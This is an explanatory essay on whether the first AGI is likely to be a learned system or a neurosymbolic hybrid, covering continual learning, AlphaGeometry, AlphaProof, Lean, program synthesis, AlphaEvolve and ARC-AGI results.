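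The AI companies' main reply is that a model might not need to change its weights, because it can learn from the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at once. Patel describes the optimists' suggestion that if an employee needs six months to become useful, those six months could be put into the window. At his rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour days comes to about two million words. Lee says in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* that the limit for leading models has been stuck at around a million tokens for a couple of years. The words alone would therefore overflow the window, and the images on the employee's screen would take up far more space.

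The model can save notes instead and load the relevant ones later. Such notes helped Claude Opus 5.5 triple its NetHack score, but they are less reliable in ordinary products. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory because it might connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Notes, like Cyc, can also hold only what the writer can put into words. Lee gave ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay, and it correctly named him as the author but couldn't explain how it had identified him. A model acquires this kind of skill in training and would struggle to write it down for its next session.

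Developers can also put new experience into the weights. They already do this slowly, by releasing a new model every few months. In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a faster method, in which a second network reads a document and immediately outputs a small change to the model's weights. The change consists of two thin grids of numbers that multiply to give a full-sized one. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two grids eight numbers wide contain 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many, so keeping a separate change for every document or customer takes little storage. Sakana's result doesn't yet show that a model can accumulate a year of such changes without being damaged.

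Byrnes doubts that any of this amounts to real continual learning. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not build on them, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a model has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a chain before it produces the next token. He argues that writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would read them with the same unchanged weights, and they would be as unintelligible as the textbooks.

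Another participant replied that a model could write an explanation of matrices suited to the way it reads, and then start from that explanation when it reached eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward the explanations that helped. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment. The nearest evidence may be from 2024, when Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate it about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Byrnes's argument might lead one to expect a worse result, but Kalamang has nouns and verbs like other languages, whereas the model in his experiment would have to learn a whole set of new concepts.

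At Anthropic, Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By the autumn, the tools in general use still depended mostly on text files. The critics are right that current systems learn poorly on the job, but they haven't shown that a wholly new method is necessary. Larger context windows, better notes and regular small updates to the weights might together be good enough for most work.

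### How long a new method would take

People often assume that if AGI needs a new method, it must be a long way off. Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a certain time can expect to last about as long again. If the last big advance was a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

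t / (a + t)

Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of an advance as important as that is 50% within sixteen years and 25% within about five. He adds that a new method would catch up quickly, because the companies already have the computers to scale it.

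The calculation is a useful counter to "far in the future", but it gives the chance of *some* major advance. If there is only a one in three chance that the next advance is what AGI needs, the 25% falls to about 8%.

Alexander also argues that companies won't take a new method seriously while scaling still works. If scaling stalls, they will try the proposals they already have, and progress will resume after a few months of confusion. This assumes that one of those proposals works. Catastrophic forgetting is a reason to doubt that, since researchers haven't solved it despite having had decades to try and a good deal of money to gain.

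In the comments, one reader said the post had undermined his reliance on Byrnes, who had persuaded him that LLMs can't become continual learners and that nobody could say how long a solution would take. Another called Byrnes's point narrow, because LLMs are no longer trained only by imitation, and suspected that the obstacle to continual learning was mostly economic. Someone replied that reinforcement learning can't turn an imitator into a continual learner, which has to train that way from the start. In response, a commenter said that a continual learner needs a different architecture, but that companies have little reason to scale one up while they train a new model every couple of months. Each customer would need a separate copy and would have to start again after every upgrade.

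Byrnes and Alexander disagree less than this exchange suggests, since both think a new and far more powerful kind of AI could arrive soon. But Byrnes would reject Alexander's conclusion that the trend in LLMs is the best guide to when that will happen, because a method that learns much more efficiently wouldn't continue that trend at the same speed.

### Would these count as modern machine learning?

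All three systems would get most of their knowledge from training, so they are mainly learned under the working definition. A mainly learned system also counts as modern machine learning if neural networks with many layers hold that knowledge. It doesn't matter where the training data comes from or whether learning stops before release.

| Proposal | Learned parts | Training signal | Designed by people | Modern machine learning? |
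|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Encoder and predictor | What happens next | Networks, penalty against useless summaries, planning procedure | Yes |
| Sutton and Silver | Values, behaviour and usually a world-model | Rewards and observations from the agent's own life | Learning algorithm, some of the goals | Yes, if it uses deep networks, as is likely |
| Byrnes | World-model, value function and planner | Prediction errors and rewards | Learning algorithm, reward program | Probably |

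Byrnes's proposal is the least certain because the brain's learning algorithm may be quite unlike today's deep learning. The system would then still be a product of machine learning, though perhaps not the modern kind. Its reward program could also become long and complicated. But a reward for curiosity contains no knowledge of chemistry or law, so even several hundred such rewards wouldn't make the system mainly hand-coded.

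The boundary with today's methods is much less clear. An LLM that updated its weights every night would no longer fit the current practice of finishing a model's training and then putting a harness around it. Forecasters might disagree about whether it was a new method or a better LLM, but they should all count it as a learned AGI.

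## Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning

A symbolic program can also help an LLM with exact logic, whether or not the LLM keeps updating its weights. Researchers have joined neural networks to symbolic programs in so many ways that you can tell very little about how a system works from the word "neurosymbolic". Marcus himself says it covers "a very large universe", according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Only some of these combinations would make the first AGI a hybrid.

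### Kautz's six types

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, described six types of neurosymbolic system in a 2020 lecture, which he later published as *The Third AI Summer*. The table reorders his types by how much work the symbolic part does while the system runs, from most to least.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| A symbolic program runs the system and calls a network | AlphaGo: a hand-written tree search asks a network which moves look promising |
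| A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | A system that finds the objects in a picture, then works out whether the rubber one is behind the green one |
| A network runs the system and calls a symbolic program | An LLM with a calculator or a logic solver |
| Logical rules shape the network or its training objective | Logic tensor networks, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 |
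| A symbolic program produces the training examples | A network that learns to integrate from millions of formulas that ordinary software has differentiated |
| Symbols go in and come out, with only a network in between | An LLM translating French into English |

The bottom row includes every LLM, because words are symbols. Anyone who uses "neurosymbolic" this broadly can safely predict that AGI will be neurosymbolic, but the prediction gives almost no information about how people will build it.

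The order doesn't measure how much knowledge people wrote by hand, either. AlphaZero belongs in the top row because a tree search runs it, although all its knowledge of good moves came from training. Kautz now works on networks that call symbolic programs. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes his research as giving LLMs formal reasoning tools and lists his 2025 paper *Tools Are All You Need*.

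### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for competition geometry, combines a language model with a deduction engine, a hand-written program that applies the rules of geometry. For example, it might have to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

1. The engine deduces everything it can from the given facts. Here it doesn't reach the answer.
2. The language model proposes one new object, the midpoint D of the side BC.
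3. The engine runs again. It now knows that BD = DC, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, and their angles at B and C must be equal.

If the proof is still incomplete, the model adds another point and the engine tries again. One Olympiad problem needed three extra points. The engine is fast and never makes a false deduction, but it can't add points itself, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

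The engine also produced the training data. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and used the engine to deduce what followed. They then traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used a point that the conclusion didn't mention, as the proof about the triangle uses D, that point became an example of a useful construction. This gave them 100 million theorems with machine-generated proofs, about 9 million of which included extra points.

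They tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Previous best program, which turns geometry into algebra | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written advice on adding points | 18 |
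| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The trained model added 11 problems to the engine's score, while the hand-written advice added only 4. This looks like further support for Sutton's argument, though the engine alone solved more than half as many problems as AlphaGeometry. Later work also strengthened the case for hand-coding. In 2024 another group combined the older algebraic program with similar deduction methods and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop. In 2025 a system called HAGeo, which used hand-written rules for adding points and no neural network, solved 28.

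Geometry is unusually well suited to this approach. It has few kinds of object, and an earlier engine used only 75 deduction rules, whereas nobody has a comparable set of rules for a task like running a hospital. Even in geometry, Trinh and colleagues had to leave out a quarter of the relevant Olympiad problems because their formal language couldn't express them.

### AlphaProof

The rest of mathematics needs a more general language. Lean is a proof checker in which a user builds a proof by typing commands called tactics, and a small core program verifies the result. To prove that there is always a prime number larger than n, for example, a user can introduce p, the smallest factor of n! + 1 apart from 1. Lean adds p to the list of known objects and shows what is left to prove, such as that p is larger than n. If p were n or less, it would divide n!, so it would also have to divide 1, which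 is impossible.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write such proofs:

1. A version of Google's Gemini translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements.
2. A smaller network read the state of an unfinished proof, proposed tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would need.
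3. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's tried the proposals, and Lean carried out each tactic or reported an error.
4. When Lean verified a proof, the network trained on it, which helped it to prove harder statements.

Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, so AlphaProof could practise by proving or disproving it.

The reward was −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs scored better. The system scored a proof by its longest branch, so if a proof split into two parts that needed three and eight more tactics, it counted −8 rather than −11.

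AlphaProof could also keep learning during a test. When the ordinary search failed to solve a problem, another model wrote variants of it, such as simpler cases, and the network trained on those before trying again. This raised the success rate on past Olympiad problems by 15 percentage points, compared with a search that had already used 12 hours of one AI chip's time per problem.

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are hybrids under the working definition. People wrote the deduction engine, Lean's tactics and the tree search, and those parts do some of the reasoning.

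### The Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days of computing, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

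In 2025 two models earned gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary prose. A version of Gemini called Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems, for 35 points. Both read the problems in English and kept to the students' time limit. The contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs, which is good evidence but less independent.

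So a separate symbolic engine isn't necessary for Olympiad mathematics. It is harder to say whether prose is the better method, because the problems had changed and the new models were almost certainly far larger than AlphaProof's three-billion-parameter network. Formal systems had also improved. Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover each wrote Lean proofs for five of the 2025 problems, though Seed-Prover needed extra time for one. All four systems failed on the sixth problem.

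### Lean in research mathematics

Lean has remained useful even though LLMs no longer need it to win medals. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 found an argument for Erdős problem 728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. Here Lean verified an argument that an LLM had already found, whereas AlphaProof had searched for its proofs within Lean.

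Checking matters more in research than in a contest because there is no official solution and there may be many claims to check. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 supposed proofs of open problems, and 50 are right. A reviewer who correctly judges 95% of the right proofs and 95% of the wrong ones will accept about 48 of each, so about half of the accepted proofs will be wrong. Lean will accept none of the wrong ones, provided that somebody can translate the arguments into its language and that its core program has no bugs.

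However, Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement it is given, which may not be the statement people meant. In late 2025 Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124, and mathematicians soon pointed out that a harder version from an earlier paper was still open. People therefore still have to read the statement, though this is much quicker than reading the proof.

The formal hybrid now looks like a temporary stage in finding proofs but a lasting part of checking them. Mathematicians needed proof checkers before LLMs could find proofs. Thomas Hales spent more than a decade on a computer-checked proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, because referees couldn't be completely sure his original proof was correct. An LLM that sends its finished proof to Lean is using the sort of tool a mathematician would use, so it doesn't count as a hybrid under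 the working definition.

### Training, tools, checkers and controllers

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) say that symbolic methods are already central to the development of frontier models. Their paper, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, came from an October workshop of CNRS, France's national research organisation. Their claim is true of symbolic programs that help with training, act as tools or check results, but much less so of those that control the whole system.

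A symbolic program can help train a neural network by generating examples or grading the model's attempts. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes several projects that train LLMs on the output of logic solvers and planners. Some include the solver's dead ends so that the model also learns to backtrack. The trained model can then run without the symbolic program, in which case the final system is entirely learned.

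A symbolic program used as a tool carries out a request from the model. In a system called LLM+P, for example, an LLM translates a task such as rearranging blocks into a formal planning language, a conventional planner finds the sequence of moves, and the LLM describes the plan in English. A program used as a checker accepts or rejects what the model produces, as Lean does with a proof or a test suite does with software. A program used as a controller determines what the system does next, as the tree search does in AlphaGo.

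These first uses have spread partly because one program can serve many different tasks. The same compiler can help a model write a game or a payroll system without having any payroll rules built in. Checking an answer is also often much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. When a check takes little computation, it can be run on millions of attempts, as reinforcement learning requires.

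A hand-written controller for general work would need rules for choosing the next step in every situation, the same problem of writing everything down that Cyc faced. It could also hold back a better model. A new model in a coding agent can immediately make better use of the old compiler, but a rigid hand-written plan would make it repeat the old steps. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that hybrids need a flexible "conductor" to coordinate their parts, and that he would regard one that worked in every field as AGI. In today's agents, the LLM already does most of the coordinating.

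Tools introduce errors of their own. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists unstable choices of tool, mistakes that carry over from one step to the next, and fragile connections between the model and the tool, and notes that these limit reliability more as the number of tools grows. Translation into formal language is often the weak point. When Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logical language, the result looked right at first, but it actually meant that the date was touching the object. Models have become far better at this since GPT-3, as AlphaProof's training data suggests, but if the translation is wrong, a solver will still reason logically from it and answer the wrong question.

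Marra and colleagues think symbolic checkers are especially promising for safety. A reward can only encourage a warehouse robot to avoid people, whereas a separate program, called a shield, can block any movement towards a place where the robot detects someone. This guarantee depends on accurate detection, so if the network labels a crouching worker as a box, the shield will let the robot continue.

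### Symbols with the wrong meaning

A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol while following every rule it has been given, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues give a small example in which a network has to read handwritten digits without being told what any of them are. It sees three images at a time and is told only that the first digit plus the second equals the third.

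A system might have to read three images of digits under the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. Given images of 2, 3 and 5, it could read them correctly, since 2 + 3 = 5, or read all three as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. It can satisfy the rule every time by calling every image 0, whatever the images show.

A little algebra shows how much information is missing. Let f(d) be the network's reading of the digit d, and suppose it always reads the same digit in the same way. If the training images include every sum up to 9, the rule requires

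f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b)

Setting a and b to 0 gives f(0) = 0. The reading of 2 must be twice the reading of 1, the reading of 3 must be three times it, and so on up to f(9) = 9 × f(1). Since f(9) must be a single digit, f(1) can only be 0 or 1. The rule therefore allows only two ways to read the digits, the correct one and one in which every digit is read as 0. A single image labeled "1" would rule out the wrong one.

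Real problems have many more possible shortcuts. A driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians might learn to treat pedestrians as red lights, because the correct action is the same for both. Nobody would notice until an engineer reused the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in standard tests. One of the systems they studied, Scallop, trains a network together with a hand-written program. To identify a leaf, the network describes its edge, shape and texture, and the program uses those descriptions to choose a species. Stein and colleagues picked out the questions that Scallop got right and a system using Gemini got wrong. Scallop's descriptions were correct for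 only 16% of these leaves. The figure was 14% for questions about pictures of simple objects and zero for stories about families. In one story, Scallop wrongly identified Benjamin as Timothy's son but still reached the right answer.

These were the cases where a shortcut was most likely, so they don't show how often Scallop goes wrong overall. But they suggest that much of its advantage on those questions came from shortcuts. Labelling the intermediate symbols would help, but then the system would no longer be learning from final answers alone, which is one of the main attractions of such systems.

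### The cost of exact inference

LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. If he means, like Sublime, that hard rules have no slope for training to follow, Marra and colleagues consider that a misconception. Suppose the training data gives the sum of two digits as 1. If p₁(0) is the probability the network gives to the first image being a 0, and so on, then

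P(sum is 1) = p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0)

As in reinforcement learning, only the network's probabilities need slopes, so training can push this probability up.

The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Five images can be read in 100,000 ways, and twenty in 10²⁰. Addition is manageable because a program can add one image at a time and keep a probability for each possible running total, which takes only 17,300 multiplications for twenty images. A school timetable, in which every lesson constrains many others, may allow no such shortcut. In the worst case, the work required by every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

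Programs can instead sample some of the combinations, or calculate upper and lower limits on the answer and stop when the two are close enough together. They can also train a second network to estimate the result. All of these methods save time by giving up some exactness, which was a large part of the reason for using symbols.

Current chips add to the problem because they run symbolic reasoning inefficiently. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured six hybrid systems, including AlphaGeometry, and found that the symbolic and probabilistic parts took between 35% and 64% of the running time. The hardware reached 97% of its maximum computing rate on matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, but only 15% on logic. Wan and colleagues designed a chip to speed up such reasoning, but AI companies have already bought hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment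 that suits neural networks much better. Hybrids may therefore benefit less than neural networks from the falling price of computation, on which Sutton's argument depends.

### Comparing hybrids with larger models

Wan and colleagues also claim that hybrids are more accurate than plain LLMs of similar size, and that small hybrids match or beat much larger commercial models. They compared hybrids with LLMs on complex reasoning, mathematics and question answering. Stein and colleagues seem to disagree, arguing that large pretrained models remove the need to train specialised neurosymbolic systems.

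The two papers compare different things. Wan and colleagues compared LLMs with and without a symbolic component. Stein and colleagues kept the symbolic program in both of their systems and changed only the network that supplies its symbols. They trained a small network for the task in one system and prompted a ready-made model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the other. Both conclusions can be true, and a system that connects a large pretrained model to a symbolic program would be consistent with both.

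Both results are weaker than the headline claim. Wan and colleagues mostly chose to study hybrids built for particular jobs, such as proving theorems or editing text under strict constraints, where a suitable symbolic method already existed. Beating a general model at one of those jobs is weak evidence that a hybrid could do the wide range of work an AGI would have to do.

In Stein and colleagues' experiment, the specialised systems won three of the five tests, by 11 percentage points at adding handwritten digits, 25 at evaluating handwritten formulas and 31 at identifying leaves. The prompted models won by 39 points on family relationships and 15 on questions about pictures. On average, the specialised systems led by 2.6 points. Stein and colleagues base their case on the better results of larger prompted models and on robustness. When they added slight noise to the handwritten formulas,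 the specialised systems lost 21 points and the prompted ones lost 6. The models they prompted are now well out of date, so the gaps have probably narrowed or reversed, though leaf texture may stay difficult because people couldn't agree on it from the photographs either.

Hybrids have a clearer advantage when data is scarce. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, told *Nature* that a purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to answer questions about the positions of objects with 99% accuracy. Her hybrid needed a tenth as many, and with 7,000 it still reached 92%. Needing fewer examples is valuable to a laboratory with a small budget, but it matters less to a company whose model has already learned about objects from billions of pictures and can apply that knowledge to the new task.

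The most useful comparison for the AGI question would be between the best current LLM, with a command line and ordinary software, and a hybrid with a hand-designed reasoner, at the same cost and on a wide range of office work. Neither paper makes this comparison. Marra and colleagues, who want hybrids to succeed, concede that academic groups would mostly struggle to compete directly with industry because they have much less data and computing power. Sutton told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". That seems too sweeping for geometry or for a robot's safety shield, but it is a reasonable guess for general work, where nobody has yet shown that a hand-designed reasoner gives a strong LLM an advantage that ordinary tools don't. Mao hopes that systems will eventually invent their own symbols and algorithms, which would make them mainly learned.

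## Neural networks that write symbolic programs

AI systems already invent algorithms on a small scale, as Mao hopes they will. A neural network can write a program that runs without the network, and the result is symbolic AI that no person wrote.

Program synthesis means searching automatically for a program that fits some examples or meets a specification. Given examples that pair [3, 1, 2] with [1, 2, 3] and [9, 4] with [4, 9], the search might try short programs until it finds one that sorts. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys methods that learn functions from data, as ordinary machine learning does, but represent them as programs.

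### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, thinks general intelligence needs program synthesis. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he distinguishes two ways of seeing that things are alike. Someone who has looked at many beetles can tell roughly how similar a new one is to the others, and neural networks are good at this. A programmer can also notice that two pieces of software have exactly the same structure, although one handles invoices and the other photographs, and replace both with a single function. Chollet thinks reasoning and planning depend on such exact matches, which are very difficult for neural networks.

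Chollet's clearest example is sorting. A network can learn to sort five numbers, but it needs a huge amount of data, still makes occasional mistakes and needs retraining to sort ten. A few lines of Python will sort a list of any length. Recognising handwritten digits is the opposite case, because thousands of lines of hand-coded rules might get only 90% of them right. Chollet concludes that a general system needs the abilities of both networks and programs.

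Program synthesis is difficult because there are too many possible programs to test. Suppose a language has 100 instructions and a task needs ten of them in the right order. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible programs, and a computer testing a million a second would need about three million years. If a neural network could narrow each choice to three instructions, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 programs would remain, and the computer could test them all in a fraction of a second. This is what Chollet means by guiding the search with intuition. The intuition has to be very good, though, because if the network leaves out the right instruction even once, the search can't find the correct program.

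He also wants the system to save useful routines in a library. If two routines from a library of 1,000 could replace the ten instructions, the search would cover only a million combinations, even without a network's help.

Chollet left Google after ten years and founded a laboratory, Ndea, with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Ndea's plan is more radical than getting an LLM to write code. A machine-made summary of an interview with Chollet, on Summify, describes a replacement for gradient descent called "symbolic descent", which would look for the most concise symbolic model of the data. One common way to define this is to minimise

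total length = length of the program + length of the corrections needed to recover the data

A one-line program can produce the even numbers up to 2,000 without error, and it is much shorter than the list. Gradient descent can't easily find such a program because changing one character usually breaks it, leaving no slope to follow. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), Macfarlane, Bonnet (who works at Ndea) and colleagues try to combine gradients with program search. They note that the special-purpose languages used in most program search take a lot of work to create and may not transfer to new subjects.

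Ndea doesn't appear to have demonstrated a general system yet.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has had more success with a simpler method, in which an LLM writes code and another program scores it. FunSearch (2023) applied this method to a puzzle related to the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three possible values each, and a "set" is three cards that are either all the same or all different in each feature. The largest collection of cards without a set has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 possible cards, and nobody knows how large a collection without a set can be.

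FunSearch worked on it like this:

1. A person wrote a short program that went through the cards in order of priority and kept each one that didn't complete a set. The person also wrote an evaluator to count the cards it kept.
2. An LLM read some of the best priority rules found so far and wrote a new one.
3. The evaluator ran the new rule, discarded it if it crashed, and otherwise scored it.
4. The best rules went into a database, which supplied the examples for the next round.

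It found a collection of 512 cards, beating the previous record of 496. The search could succeed even if most of the LLM's suggestions were useless, because the evaluator rejected bad ones with little computation.

AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the same loop but can change whole programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, and the system keeps some variety among the surviving programs. Otherwise one early success could take over the database and stop the search from finding anything better.

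One of its best-known results is a faster way to multiply grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two 4 × 4 grids takes 64 multiplications, and applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 when the entries are complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it equalled the best known method for 38 of the 54 grid sizes tested and beat it for 14. Saving one multiplication matters because a large grid can be treated as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones, and the saving repeats at each level. For grids of 4,096 × 4,096 there are six levels, so the new method needs

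(48/49)⁶ = 0.88

times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or 12% fewer. The extra additions could easily cancel that out on a real computer.

AlphaEvolve can also improve search programs. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), it rewrote a program that searches for a tighter theoretical limit on how fast the number of steps in matrix multiplication has to grow as the matrices get larger. Each version ran for about five hours on one chip. The researchers then checked the final limit using exact fractions, so rounding errors couldn't have produced it.

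People still do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out how to pose their problems, because an obvious request often didn't lead AlphaEvolve to a good solution. AlphaEvolve's programs can also find the best answer without identifying the mathematical principle behind it. In one problem from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evaluator tested only perfect-square sizes, and AlphaEvolve found the best answer for all of them, sometimes with such a program.

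A much simpler feedback loop can also help a lot. ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* describes an experiment with Idris, a programming language with about 2,000 public code repositories, compared with 24 million for Python. GPT-5 solved 39% of a set of Idris exercises by itself and about 60% with manuals. When it received the compiler's error messages and could try up to 20 times to fix each error, it solved 96%.

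### From program search to reasoning models

Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, to measure how well a system handles problems it couldn't have prepared for. Each task usually has three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with blue. The player gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but needs more careful reasoning.

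*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), both by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, cover the contests on these tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a later system that combines several models.

| Test | Date | Method | Score | Cost per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Hand-written program search | 20% | Low | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o writing Python programs | 43% | Up to about $20 | Chollet and colleagues |
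| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Network that trains on each task's examples | 53.5% | About $0.10 | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model | 76% | About $200 | *Deep Learning with Python* |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | o3 with much more computation | 88% | Over $20,000 | *Deep Learning with Python* |
| ARC-AGI-1 | By Mar 2026 | Several models combined | 94.5% | $11.40 | *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* |
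| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | – | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, which trains on each task's examples | 24% | $0.20 | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness from the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | By Mar 2026 | Several models combined | 72.9% | $38.90 | *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* |
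| ARC-AGI-2 | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – | ARC Prize |

The two costs for the 2024 contests are estimates from the spending limits, and some of the scores come from different sets of tasks.

Program search was far ahead of deep learning at first. In 2020 no deep learning entry scored above 1%, and the winner tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt got GPT-4o to write thousands of Python programs for each task and repair the most promising ones. This raised its score to 43%, from 5% when it answered directly. But the best hand-written search had already reached 40% by then, which makes Greenblatt's result look less impressive.

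Test-time training then outperformed both. It adjusts the network's weights using the few examples in each task, and the network then predicts the new grid without writing a program. Reasoning models such as o3 generate reasoning in words before they answer.

Chollet was right that bigger base models wouldn't be enough. He estimates that developers scaled them up about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to about 10%. The models that eventually solved the tests were built mainly through text prediction and reinforcement learning, which weakens his case for symbolic search.

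His reply, in a passage that Willison quotes, is that o3 is "a form of deep learning-guided program search", in which the programs are chains of thought in ordinary language. The comparison has some merit, since a chain of thought can set out steps, test them and go back. But if any written reasoning counts as a program, his claim no longer distinguishes Ndea's method from an LLM. Chains of thought also lack the main advantage of the sorting program, which is that a computer can run it exactly, every time.

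The recent scores may exaggerate the models' ability to handle new problems. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt used only numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning referred to the test's standard colours, such as green for 3. That suggests it had trained on a lot of ARC data. They also thought fundamental new ideas were still needed to improve efficiency, rather than accuracy. Costs have fallen quickly since o3, though. The combined system in the table beat o3's best score for less than a thousandth of the price.

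Very small systems offer evidence on both sides. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program search that uses no neural network. By their own figures, it solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each, and combining it with NVARC gave 31.5% on the contest leaderboard. They don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a project that began with a network meant to guide an evolutionary search for the right grid. The search worked less well than its designers hoped, but a 75-million-parameter network they had built to suggest candidates solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks by itself, though only 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

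### Code written inside the AI companies

AI companies already use LLMs to write much of their own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Both figures are self-reported, and companies may differ in how they count code that a model suggested and a person partly rewrote. For comparison, ITPro cites a study in *Science* that put AI's share of Python contributions on GitHub in the United States at 29% at the end of 2024.

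Most such software prepares training data, divides work among chips, runs experiments or serves the finished model to customers, so it isn't a sign that hand-written or symbolic AI is returning. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. The improved code is symbolic and machine-written, but it contains no knowledge of law or chemistry, and Gemini would work just as well if Google deleted the training code once training ended.

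An AI system could also design its successor's architecture. In 2016 Google researchers trained one neural network to propose designs for others, and the best designs were still neural networks that had to learn from data. A future system might well propose something very different, such as the method Ndea is looking for. But the companies would choose it only if it worked better than a larger neural network, and the systems proposing designs have far more information about neural networks than about any alternative.

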